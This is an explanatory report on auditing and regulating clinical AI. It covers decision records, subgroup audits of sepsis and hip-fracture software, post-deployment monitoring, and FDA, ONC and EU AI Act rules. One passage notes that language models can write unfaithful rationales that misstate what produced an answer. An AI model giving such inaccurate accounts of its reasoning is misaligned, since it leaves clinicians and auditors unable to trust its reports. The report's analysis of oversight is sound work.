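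In the fourth, the patient had pancreatitis, but an ultrasound report described the findings as compatible with an inflamed gallbladder, and the agent had never ordered a pancreatic enzyme test. Adding the lipase result didn't change the diagnosis, but it lowered the confidence to 0.62, which would have sent the case to a clinician. A hospital could act on this finding, for instance by requiring a lipase test before the software can settle such a case. Ignoring imaging reports would do far more harm than good, given how much accuracy fell without CT.

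One of the four may barely count as an error. A CT scan taken the day after a gallbladder operation showed bleeding, which the agent gave as its diagnosis. The hospital's recorded diagnosis was the inflamed gallbladder that had led to the operation.

Because the study used old records, the agent could see only the results of tests that the patient's real clinicians had ordered. It found a report for 72% of the CT scans it requested, but for only 15% of the MRI scans. All the patients had been admitted with one of the 12 diseases, so the study can't show how often the agent would diagnose a serious disease in someone with harmless pain. No clinician used the agent to treat a patient. Bao and colleagues add that a hospital would have to check the confidence scores and thresholds on its own patients.

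The fixed options prevent the model from proposing a test that doesn't exist, but they also exclude waiting two hours and examining the patient again, which is sometimes the best thing to do. An auditor can't use a log of every option's probability to find a good option that the designers left out.

### What a full record can't settle

A stored rationale, like one shown on screen, may omit what actually produced the answer. Seck wants institutions to record reasoning as it occurs instead of reconstructing it later from prompts and outputs. This makes it harder to revise the account after a bad outcome. But a language model can write an unfaithful rationale as easily during a decision as after it, so a reviewer should treat the rationale as part of the output.

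Replay is also unreliable because language models can answer the same input differently, even with settings meant to prevent this, as Zhang and colleagues note. At a hospital in San Diego, Noori and colleagues logged a language model that answered each question about a patient's record several times. Its answers all agreed for 83.6% of patient-question pairs. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) examines patients whom an agent misdiagnosed in the first of five runs but diagnosed correctly in most of the others.

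Re-running the assistant could easily mislead a committee in such a case. Suppose the assistant would rank the woman's clot first in 80% of runs, but didn't on the day she came in. One re-run would probably rank it first, and five re-runs would all do so about a third of the time. The committee needs the original output to know what the assistant showed that day, and many re-runs to estimate how often it fails to rank the clot first.

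If the vendor has withdrawn the model, the committee can't re-run it. A model still on sale may have changed under the same name. *MIRA* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to the agent of the same name, recommends recording the exact model for this reason. Developers replace models quickly. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* notes that the original MIRA agent and Google's AMIE ran on language models that were already outdated when the studies appeared.

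Decision2Care's main results came from Jev, a model that Bao and colleagues used through an outside company's service, so repeating them exactly depends on that company. Two models that ran locally reached similar accuracy, but replaying a Jev case on one of them would test a different system. A hospital can avoid depending on an outside company by keeping a copy of the model it uses on its own computers, as Zhang and colleagues propose.

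Someone with access to the record could also alter it. Seck's design makes changes easier to detect by giving each entry a hash, a short code computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code. If someone changes the discharge reason in the fourth entry, that entry's code and all later ones no longer match. A person who controls the whole system could recompute all the codes, so the hospital should regularly store the latest one somewhere that person can't reach. The chain can't show whether an entry was true when it was written, or whether someone failed to record something.

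Detailed records also create a privacy risk, because they contain patients' identities and illnesses and show how individual clinicians behave. Noori and colleagues suggest storing references to clinical data instead of copies, keeping detailed traces for a shorter time than summaries, and recording full traces only for a sample of cases or when a risk score is high. All of these can weaken an audit. A reference is useless if the hospital later overwrites the value it points to. Choosing cases by risk score would also miss some of the most important ones, because a patient whose clot the software overlooked may well have a low score. The law may set a minimum period for keeping records, but a hospital still has to decide how much detail to keep.

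Clinicians may write differently if they know a committee could use the record against them. A physician might enter "clot considered, unlikely" for every patient with chest pain, which protects her but makes the entry worthless as evidence of what she thought. Compulsory reason boxes could make this worse by encouraging stock phrases. Automatic timestamps help a little, since they would show if she added a reason after the patient collapsed. Hospitals might get more honest reasons if they kept reviews meant for learning separate from disciplinary ones, though a court may still be able to demand the record.

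Hindsight can distort how a committee or a court reads even an honest and complete record. To limit this, the committee could give reviewers only the information available at 15:10 and mix the case with similar ones that ended well.

Bao and colleagues did something like this when three intensive-care clinicians reviewed Decision2Care's predictions of death without knowing what had happened to the patients. The clinicians rated the prediction as at least defensible in 182 of 216 reviews, even though the researchers had deliberately included many wrong predictions. Only 34 reviews did not give that rating, so at least 65 of the 99 reviews of wrong 90-day predictions must have given it. The reviewers may have been too lenient, but a reasonable prediction can also turn out to be wrong. To decide whether 0.21 was a reasonable probability for the woman with the clot, the committee would have to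 know how often other patients with the same score had a clot.

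## How a clinical AI system is audited across many patients

The committee can check whether the probability of 0.21 was reasonable only by counting how many earlier patients with similar estimates had a clot. If the assistant gave about 300 earlier patients a probability near 0.21 and roughly 60 of them had a clot, the figure was reasonable. If 150 of them did, the assistant badly underestimates the risk and has probably misled physicians about other patients too.

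Reviews of single cases can't establish error rates, however complete each decision record is. Hospitals mostly review a case because someone noticed harm. A committee that sees ten missed clots can't tell whether the software missed 5% of 200 patients with clots or 0.05% of 20,000. It also can't tell whether the software misses clots more often in women than in men unless it knows how many clots the software caught in each group.

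Averages over many patients can also be misleading. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a condition that appears in 5% of notes. A model that always outputs "no" is 95% accurate but misses every case. Auditors therefore look at sensitivity, which would be 0% here, though sensitivity is also an average and so can be misleading too.

### A failure that the total conceals

In an invented example, a hospital checks its sepsis software against a year of records and requires a sensitivity of at least 85%.

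| Ward | Patients with sepsis | Patients the software caught in time | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 120 | 113 | 94% |
| Surgery | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| Cancer | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| All | 200 | 180 | 90% |

The software passes the audit but misses half the infections on the cancer ward. This may be because it relies on a raised white-cell count, and chemotherapy can leave patients with too few white cells to produce one. These patients are also among the most likely to die of an infection.

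An update could make this worse while improving overall sensitivity. If the new version catches 118 cases in the emergency department and only 7 on the cancer ward, overall sensitivity rises to 91%.

Because the sample is only twenty patients, the true sensitivity on the cancer ward could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, but even 70% is well below the hospital's requirement. If the ward had had four cases and the software had missed two, the hospital could have concluded very little and would have needed more cases, perhaps from earlier years or other hospitals.

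### The steps of a medical algorithmic audit

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, set out a procedure for finding such failures. They adapted it from a general method for auditing AI and from failure modes and effects analysis, which engineers use to list the ways a system could fail. They aim to find the worst mistake a system could make, not its best performance. They also count a correct output as an error if the software produced it in a flawed way, because the same flaw is likely to produce wrong outputs later.

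Their main example comes from Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), who audited their own software for finding hip fractures on X-rays in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*. The software did better than five radiologists on 400 X-rays from an Adelaide hospital, half of them with fractures. It detected 95.5% of the fractures and correctly cleared 99.5% of the X-rays without fractures.

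**Defining the intended use.** The auditors write down what the software is for, which patients it covers and what happens after each output. The hip software was for emergency patients, and a positive result would lead to admission under the orthopaedic team. Its developers had excluded X-rays showing metal implants, so the evidence does not cover patients with an artificial hip. Auditors also state what improvement the hospital expects, such as faster surgery, because accurate software may not produce it.

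The auditors map possible failures by following a case from the X-ray machine to the treatment and listing what could go wrong at each point. They score each failure for severity, frequency and how easily staff would detect it, then combine the scores into a risk priority number. The hip audit used four-point scales for severity and frequency. It left out detection because most of the failures were hard for staff to detect, so their detection scores would have been nearly the same.

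Liu and colleagues warn against treating this number as a measure of safety. If auditors multiply the scores, as engineers commonly do, a failure that could kill someone but happens at most twice a year gets a 4 (4 × 1), the same as a trivial failure that happens several times a day (1 × 4). The number is useful for deciding what to examine first, but a hospital shouldn't accept a risk just because its number is low.

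The auditors then collect the test data, earlier evaluations, a description of the training data and, if possible, the model. They don't particularly need the training data itself, because a model can make almost no errors on the cases it learned from and still do badly on new patients.

An audit tests the system on subgroups of patients and on unusual cases. Some subgroups are obvious in advance, such as those defined by age, sex and ethnicity. Others depend on the task, and someone may have to label them by hand. For example, software for detecting a pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make the lung collapse) had an overall area under the curve of 0.87. The figure was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, but 0.77 for those without one. The software had partly learned to recognise the drain, so it performed worse on patients who had not yet been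 treated.

Auditors also read through the errors to look for patterns nobody predicted. In the hip audit, a radiologist noticed that several of the software's ten errors involved abnormal bones. The team then labeled every such case and found six, from patients with Paget's disease (which distorts bone) or a badly deformed hip joint. The software was wrong about three of the six, compared with 2.5% of all 400 cases. Such a small sample is weak evidence about the true error rate, but it helped the team decide where to look next. The software had also missed a badly displaced fracture that a person would consider easy to detect.

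Finally, auditors can alter the inputs. DeGrave and colleagues, whom Liu and colleagues cite, showed that the position of a patient's shoulders and the letters marking left and right could mislead software for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays.

The most serious finding of the hip audit was that the software caught only 75% of the fractures at a second hospital, Stanford. The area under the curve on the 81 X-rays from Stanford was 0.980, hardly lower than the 0.994 in Adelaide, but this measure depends only on how the software ranks cases. At Stanford, the software still ranked nearly all the fractures above the healthy hips, but it gave many of the fractures lower scores than similar ones had received in Adelaide. Ten of the 40 fractures scored below 0.62, the cut-off for reporting a fracture.

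**Judging the consequences.** Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concluded that this drop would make the software clinically unusable at Stanford. The same error rate might be tolerable at a hospital where every patient with hip pain gets a second scan anyway. Whether an error rate is acceptable therefore depends on the hospital as well as the software. Liu and colleagues ask auditors to report even errors that staff caught in time, because another hospital may not catch them.

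Developers can repair a model by retraining it, changing its cut-off or narrowing its intended use. Lowering the Stanford cut-off to 0.0001 raised sensitivity to about 97%, but specificity, the share of healthy hips the model correctly cleared, fell from 100% to about 88%. The team chose this cut-off after seeing the results, so a hospital would have to confirm it on new X-rays.

A hospital usually can't change the model, but it can add human review, stop using the software for some patients or withdraw it. Excluding patients with deformed hips works only if staff can identify them before the software runs. It may also leave those patients with slower care than everyone else, which Liu and colleagues consider an injustice in itself.

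### Two faults that outside researchers found

Epic sells the most widely used electronic health record in American hospitals, which came with a model for predicting sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its area under the curve was 0.63, while Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents. At the cut-off they tested, the model produced alerts for 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

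Part of the difference may come from timing. If a model uses antibiotic orders as an input, its score rises after a physician suspects an infection. The alert then counts as correct but gives her no new information. McKinney and colleagues warn against including such later steps in test data, citing antibiotics in a sepsis evaluation as an example.

The news outlet STAT reported in 2022 that Epic was revising the model. The new version relied less on antibiotic orders, and Epic recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before use. The Michigan figures therefore describe an old version at one health system. Outside researchers have since tested enough of Epic's tools to make a 2026 meta-analysis possible, which Richwine and colleagues cite.

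*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found a different kind of fault in an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra help with complex illnesses. According to the summary in *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, a survey of academic physicians, Black patients were significantly sicker than White patients with the same risk score, because the algorithm predicted healthcare costs instead of illness. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

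Auditors could have missed this with a subgroup table like the one above. If they had compared predicted with actual costs for each race, the algorithm would have looked fair, because it predicted costs about equally well for both. They had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict, which is why defining the intended use comes first in the audit.

Obermeyer's team then worked with the developer on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, and reported that this reduced the bias by 84%. The result showed that the fault could be fixed, but not which version health systems went on to use.

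### Monitoring after deployment

An audit before launch covers the software, the patients and the hospital only as they were then. Drift can begin the next day, for example if the laboratory starts using a new analyser that gives slightly higher lactate readings. Staff can detect some drift quickly by tracking the inputs and the number of alerts. If the sepsis software normally produces 40 alerts a day and suddenly produces 70, someone should investigate before any outcome is known.

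Outcomes take longer to measure. The Swedish mammography trial had to wait two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. Data on small groups also accumulate slowly, since the cancer ward in the example has only 20 cases of sepsis a year. Some outcomes never reach the hospital. If the hip software misses a fracture and the patient goes to a different hospital, the first hospital's records show a correctly cleared hip. Liu and colleagues suggest filling such gaps with registers of adverse events and complaints from users, while stating clearly how incomplete these sources are.

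Override rates are available immediately, but on their own they do not show whether the alerts are good. If physicians override 90% of alerts, the alerts may be useless or the physicians may be too busy to read them. In the Kenyan trial, for instance, clinical officers rarely followed sound advice in full. A falling override rate could mean that the software has improved or that staff have stopped checking it. To find out, a hospital has to have clinicians judge a random sample of accepted and rejected alerts without knowing which were accepted.

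Auditing is difficult because successful treatment can make an accurate prediction look wrong. Suppose software correctly gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk of deteriorating overnight. Nurses watch them closely and treat them early, preventing half of the deteriorations. Only 15 patients get worse, so the software appears to have doubled the true risk. It would look more accurate on a ward where staff ignored its predictions. If the developers retrain it on the records of the treated patients, it will assign similar patients a 15% risk. Nurses may then watch them less closely, and 30 in every 100 will again deteriorate.

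A hospital can avoid the distortion by first running the software silently, without showing clinicians its scores. This shows how well the software predicts under existing care, but not whether alerts help. The hospital could then introduce the alerts on a few randomly chosen wards at a time and compare patients' outcomes. It could also withhold alerts from a random sample of patients, although this is hard to defend once there is good evidence that the alerts save lives.

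Liu and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on "hard stop" thresholds, below which the hospital immediately stops using the software. The sepsis hospital might choose an overall sensitivity of 80%. It would need a separate threshold for the cancer ward, because overall sensitivity could stay above 80% indefinitely while the software missed half the sepsis cases there. It would also need a plan for working without the alerts, in case staff have come to depend on them.

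### How many American hospitals test their software

An analysis of the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey found that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. According to MedTech Dive, 61% of those hospitals evaluated their models with their own data. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) reports that 44% did so to check for bias.

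Chang and colleagues report from the next year's survey that the share of hospitals testing all or most of their models for bias rose from 44% in 2023 to 57% in 2024, and the share testing for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%. Including hospitals that tested only some of their models, 74% tested for bias in 2024.

Most of the rest said they didn't know (21% for bias, 15% for accuracy and 18% for monitoring after launch). Only about 3% to 5% said that they did none. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, so it's worrying that a fifth of these people couldn't say whether anyone had checked for bias, though a clinical department may have done so without telling them.

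Reviews sometimes repeat these figures without saying whether hospitals tested most of their models or only some. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* says that 56.9% of hospitals assessed bias, which appears to be the share that tested all or most models. It also cites a survey in which 47.4% of hospitals did not assess accuracy. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 3% above and probably reflects a different question or set of hospitals.

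None of these numbers shows how good the tests were. Everson and colleagues explain that the survey asked hospitals what proportion of their models they had evaluated with local data. A hospital that calculated one overall accuracy figure could give the same answer as one that tested every ward. Richwine and colleagues' analysis of the 2025 survey covers adoption, not testing. Hospitals also can't test tools they don't know about, and the *AMA DiMe Phase 1 Landscape Report* notes that clinicians and patients often use AI outside formal governance.

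Published research is a poor substitute for local tests, especially for the newest products. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only 2.5% of publications on medical language models had a randomised, controlled or prospective design. Among publications on agents, 7 out of 678 did.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to continue overseeing the software after launch. Yesil's conclusion that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent" goes too far, because a study can leave out a committee that exists, and a hospital's data team may monitor software without clinicians. The article doesn't name the review or its authors, so readers can't easily check how the reviewers defined oversight.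 With only 12 studies, the finding doesn't contradict the 79% of hospitals that reported some monitoring, but it raises the question of who does it.

### Who should do the audit

| Auditor | Access | Incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital staff | Patients' records, outcomes and the way the ward really works; rarely the model's code | They want safe care, but may be judging software that their own managers chose |
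| The vendor | The code, the training data and sometimes results from many hospitals; often little about what later happened to patients | It can repair the faults it finds, but may lose sales by publishing them |
| An independent auditor | Whatever the hospital and vendor agree to share | It has no product to defend, but may depend on one of them for its next contract |

Liu and colleagues think that auditors can get most of the benefit of full access to the code by submitting new cases and reading the outputs, and they ask developers to provide a way of doing this. A hospital can require this in the contract, along with the right to publish the results. Without that right, a hospital that found a fault might be unable to warn others using the same software.

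The hip audit shows that developers can expose serious faults in their own work. But the developers who ran it were mostly university researchers with no outside funding for the study, and a company with a product on the market would have had more to lose. In the Epic and Obermeyer cases, the researchers were independent of the developer and could compare the software's scores with what had happened to the patients.

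Hospitals' own results need similar caution. The handbook chapter *Clinical Domain* reports that sepsis software from Bayesian Health, a different vendor, found 46% more cases than older tools, with a tenth of the false alerts, across more than 760,000 patient encounters at Cleveland Clinic. The chapter credits careful local testing and monitoring. The figures come from Cleveland Clinic, which had chosen the software and was expanding its use, so an outside check would make them more convincing.

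Liu and colleagues want hospitals and developers to audit together, but they leave open who should be in charge and note that few clinicians have the necessary training. Accreditation may give hospitals a reason to find people who do. HIT Consultant reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary certificate for responsible use of AI in June 2026. Its standards cover how a hospital manages its AI, including bias reduction and safety monitoring, so a certificate wouldn't by itself show that a particular sepsis model works on the cancer ward.

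Small and independent hospitals would benefit most from outside help. Chang and colleagues found that these hospitals were less likely to test their models locally, and many see too few patients to test subgroups. A hospital with two cases of sepsis a year among its cancer patients would need a decade to fill the cancer row of the table. Ten such hospitals with the same software could fill it in a year by giving their results to one auditor, although the software might still fail at just one of them.

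## What the law requires on oversight and records

Accreditation is voluntary, and none of the main American or European rules in force in December 2026 requires a hospital to keep the full decision record that the committee needed in the missed-clot case. One test in American device law is whether a clinician could check the software's advice. European law will require logs and human oversight, but for medical devices these duties don't begin until August 2028.

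### The four American criteria

Software intended for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device in the United States, which brings it under the FDA. Congress made an exception for some decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory-test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
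2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a healthcare professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

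The FDA explains how it reads these criteria in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The first two concern the type of data. A single laboratory glucose result is medical information, but glucose readings every 30 minutes from a continuous monitor form a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. The third criterion excludes software that advises patients, such as UpDoc's insulin app.

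The fourth criterion is the closest American law comes to requiring interpretability. The FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for and which inputs it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should also identify missing or unexpected data for each patient. Developers may use other methods if clinicians can still review the basis for a recommendation.

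The FDA regards two of its example products as devices because they don't give clinicians enough information to review the basis for their recommendations. One lists follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. Clinicians have enough time to consider the list, but they can't tell which facts from the patient's record the software used, which of these mattered most, or whether the training cases resembled their own patients. The other ranks treatments for depression by their results in clinical studies, but it doesn't provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

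Under this reading, the warning about warfarin would probably be exempt if the physician can look up its source. The sepsis software would not be exempt, because the FDA lists alarms for life-threatening conditions such as sepsis among its examples of devices. The FDA does not require makers of exempt software to prove that it works, report injuries or keep logs. The health secretary can bring a type of software back under regulation if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, but only after a public comment period.

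The criterion does not specify whether an explanation has to be faithful. The FDA says that clinicians will understand a recommendation more easily if they can see how the software's logic applied to the patient, and that some developers may need to run usability tests. A usability test can show that physicians understand a language model's written rationale, but not that it is faithful.

### What the FDA changed in 2026

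The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a slightly corrected version on 29 January. Guidance describes how the FDA currently interprets the law and which products the agency intends to pursue, but doesn't bind developers or the agency.

The main change concerns software that gives one recommendation instead of several. The 2022 guidance classed such software as a device. The FDA now says it won't enforce device requirements if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets all the other criteria. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out that the FDA still considers a single output to fail the third criterion. The software therefore remains a device in law, and the agency could presumably resume enforcement without any action by Congress.

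Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". One of the agency's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. But several drugs may suit an ordinary urinary infection. It is unclear whether the software would then have to list them all, and its developer can hardly know how many drugs will suit each future patient.

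Another example is software that suggests a diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results. It may show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". In the case of the missed clot, the screen showed "Pneumonia likely" although the software gave pulmonary embolism a probability of 0.21. That is too high to call highly improbable, so this display would probably not qualify. Changing a prompt so that the software shows one leading diagnosis instead of a list could therefore affect the product's legal status as well as the patient's care.

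In 2022 the FDA treated time-critical use as a reason for software to fail the third criterion. It now relies mainly on the fourth, because a clinician who has to act quickly is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The agency adds that urgency makes automation bias worse. Some of its examples of devices still cite both criteria, but software that issues a single urgent instruction can't benefit from the new leniency in either case, because it fails the fourth.

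The FDA illustrates the difference with pairs of similar products. It would not pursue software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours. It would also not pursue software that recommends either a surgeon or more conservative care for chronic back pain, but it would regulate a version for back pain after an accident. The guidance sets no cutoff in minutes or hours for when a decision becomes time-critical, so developers have to judge the cases in between themselves.

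### Transparency rules for electronic health records

A second set of American rules covers electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, sets the standards for certifying them. Hospitals have a strong reason to buy certified products because providers need them to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

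ONC's 2024 HTI-1 rule added requirements for decision support. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet Decision Support Interventions* (2024), users had to be able to review a tool's "source attributes" by the end of 2024. For a predictive tool, these include its intended use, training data and validation results. People often call this the "model card" requirement, and it covers language models as well as older risk scores. Developers of predictive tools also had to manage the risks and keep the information up to date.

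From the start, the rule required developers of certified record systems to supply this information only for tools that came with their own products, not for models that hospitals had built themselves. Like any model card, the information also didn't record individual decisions.

Most of these requirements are about to end. In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, known as HTI-5, that would remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and cut the model-card requirement. The final version, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that ONC removed only 14 criteria, but also removed all the source-attribute requirements and the risk-management requirements for predictive tools. The rule takes effect on 28 December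 2026, except for some provisions that take effect on 1 January 2027.

ONC justified its proposal to remove the requirement partly by the lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The requirement had applied for only about a year by then, which is little time to demonstrate utility. A physician with ten minutes per patient may never open a page about training data, but the information was arguably more useful to the committee that chooses a hospital's software. If the committee learns that developers tested a sepsis model on very few cancer patients, it knows to check the model on the cancer ward first.

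According to National Law Review, developers may still have duties under customer contracts, FDA rules and anti-discrimination laws. Hospitals can also require the same information before buying, though this will be easier for a large system than for a small independent hospital. Vendors that want to stay exempt from device regulation have another reason to keep publishing much of it, because the FDA recommends providing similar information under its fourth criterion. ONC may change the rules again. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reported in November that another proposal, HTI-6, could appear before the end of the year.

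### Logs and human oversight in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for AI that it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use it in their work. A company that sells sepsis software is a provider, and a hospital that uses it is a deployer. Four articles of the Act deal most directly with records and oversight.

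- **Article 12** requires that the system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works.
- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.
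- **Article 19** requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law sets a different one.
- **Article 26** requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months.

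Article 12 falls well short of the decision record in the clot case. It sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people at a distance by features such as their faces. For clinical software, it doesn't specify that the log must show what the physician saw or why she rejected the advice. A provider could plausibly argue that logging the time, the software version and the output is enough.

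Six months may also be too short. The Swedish mammography trial, for example, counted missed cancers over two years. If a hospital deletes a screening system's logs after six months, it can't find out what the software showed for most of the patients whose cancers were missed. Because the law also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, a regulator has grounds to ask for longer, but a hospital that relies on the minimum may not realise this until someone needs the logs.

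The Act relies on medical-device law to identify most high-risk clinical software. AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess the device. European device law requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. It has no equivalent of the American exemption for software that lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations, so a tool that is exempt from device regulation in the United States may be high-risk in the EU.

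Device law is already in force and requires manufacturers to evaluate their products clinically and monitor them after sale. The AI Act lets manufacturers add AI-specific risks to the risk and quality systems they already run under device law, instead of building separate ones. It also puts more duties directly on hospitals than device law, which is aimed mainly at manufacturers.

### When the European duties begin

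The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as certain uses in employment. For AI in medical devices, all four articles above apply from 2 August 2028.

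The high-risk rules will apply to software already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly. A company that sells its first copy of a sepsis model in July 2028 could go on selling the same model for years without meeting them. Retraining the model on new patients could bring it under the rules, if that counts as a significant change. Systems intended for use by public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

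The requirements may also become lighter. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements in those areas. It may limit Articles 12, 14 and 19, among others, but not Article 26, so hospitals' duties are less likely to be reduced than manufacturers'. The Omnibus doesn't allow the Commission to reduce the overall level of protection. Nobody yet knows how much of the logging requirement will still apply to medical devices.

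Providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the Omnibus makes clear that they don't have to guarantee any particular level. A hospital could probably satisfy this duty with a short course, which may not do much to prevent automation bias.

### The United Kingdom and the American Medical Association

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute like the EU's. Software with a medical purpose falls under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces. Northern Ireland follows EU device law. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their devices after sale. In England, NHS safety standards for health software require the organisation deploying it to keep a hazard log and have a clinician oversee the software's safety assessment. Under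 these rules, a hospital may have to consider in advance how an insulin tool might fail, but it doesn't have to store what the tool recommended for each patient.

Professional bodies can ask for more than the law does. At its annual meeting in June 2026, the AMA adopted policies on decision support and on insurers' use of AI. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports that the AMA will work with specialist societies, regulators and developers on standards for attributing evidence, validating tools and explaining their output. It will also press for regular audits, including a comprehensive annual review, and for further audits after significant changes to a model, its training data or clinical guidelines. The policy on insurers opposes replacing a physician's review with autonomous or semi-autonomous AI.

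These policies direct the AMA's own lobbying and standards work, so hospitals are not legally required to follow them. The proposed audit triggers are sensible because they would catch an update that a yearly check might not catch for eleven months. But the AMA adopted its policy on evidence attribution only a few months before ONC removed the most similar federal requirement.

### A list of options and an urgent instruction

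Two hypothetical products, both based on the FDA's examples, show how differently these rules can apply. The first helps kidney specialists choose a treatment for kidney failure. It uses a patient's diagnosis, laboratory results and age to list options, such as two types of dialysis and referral for a transplant. Beside each option, it shows the supporting guideline passage, how the patient meets the criteria, and any missing information.

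The second advises emergency physicians about strokes. It reads the radiologist's written report of a brain scan together with facts about the patient, and displays one message: "Give clot-dissolving drug now". The drug can prevent disability, but it can also cause fatal bleeding.

| Rules and their status in December 2026 | Kidney tool | Stroke tool |
|---|---|---|
| American device law (in force) | Probably exempt | A device |
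| American model-card requirement (ends on 28 December) | Applies if the tool comes with a certified health record | Applies on the same condition |
| European device law (in force) | Probably a device | A device, probably in a higher risk class |
| AI Act's rules on logs and oversight (from August 2028) | Apply if device law requires an outside assessment | Apply |
| AMA policy on evidence and audits (voluntary) | Recommended | Recommended |

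In the United States, the kidney tool meets the first criterion for exemption because it uses laboratory results rather than raw signals. It meets the third because it offers options, and the fourth because the specialist has time to read the guideline. But if the developer replaced the guideline with its own ranking and didn't disclose the studies behind it, the tool would have the same fault as the depression software.

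The stroke tool also avoids analysing the scan, since it reads only the radiologist's report. It still fails the third criterion because it gives a specific instruction, and the fourth because the decision is urgent. Naming its sources on screen would not exempt it. Its developer would therefore have to meet the FDA's device requirements, which generally means showing evidence of safety before sale.

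This division seems reasonable, because if a physician can't check the advice in time, someone should have checked the software beforehand. But regulation doesn't give the emergency physician more time, and the FDA's review doesn't establish whether the tool is right about her patient. If the radiologist's report describes an old bleed ambiguously, for example, the tool might be wrong, and she can catch the mistake only by reading the report herself or speaking to the radiologist.

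### Where the opportunity to review exists only on paper

The kidney specialist may not be able to check the advice either. Suppose the tool cites three guidelines, the relevant parts take a specialist half an hour to read, and her clinic allows ten minutes per patient. She can't read them during the appointment, but the tool is still exempt. The FDA judges the fourth criterion by what the developer intends and provides, and the developer designed the tool for a specialist with enough time. The FDA's criteria don't cover how a clinic schedules its patients.

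Specialists may also struggle to find some of the information. The FDA lets developers describe the algorithm and its validation in the labelling, which can be a separate document. A hospital might store this document with its purchasing records, where no specialist would look for it during a consultation. A short link next to the recommendation would help without overloading the screen, which the guidance rightly discourages.

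European law goes further because Article 26 puts duties on the hospital, but it doesn't set a maximum number of decisions per overseer. The physician in the earlier example has twenty minutes to sign forty insulin orders. She is trained and has the authority to reject any order, and the screen has a button for doing so. On a narrow reading, the provider has satisfied Article 14 and the hospital has satisfied Article 26. A regulator could argue that thirty seconds per order doesn't amount to "necessary support", but it might first have to find out how many orders she receives.

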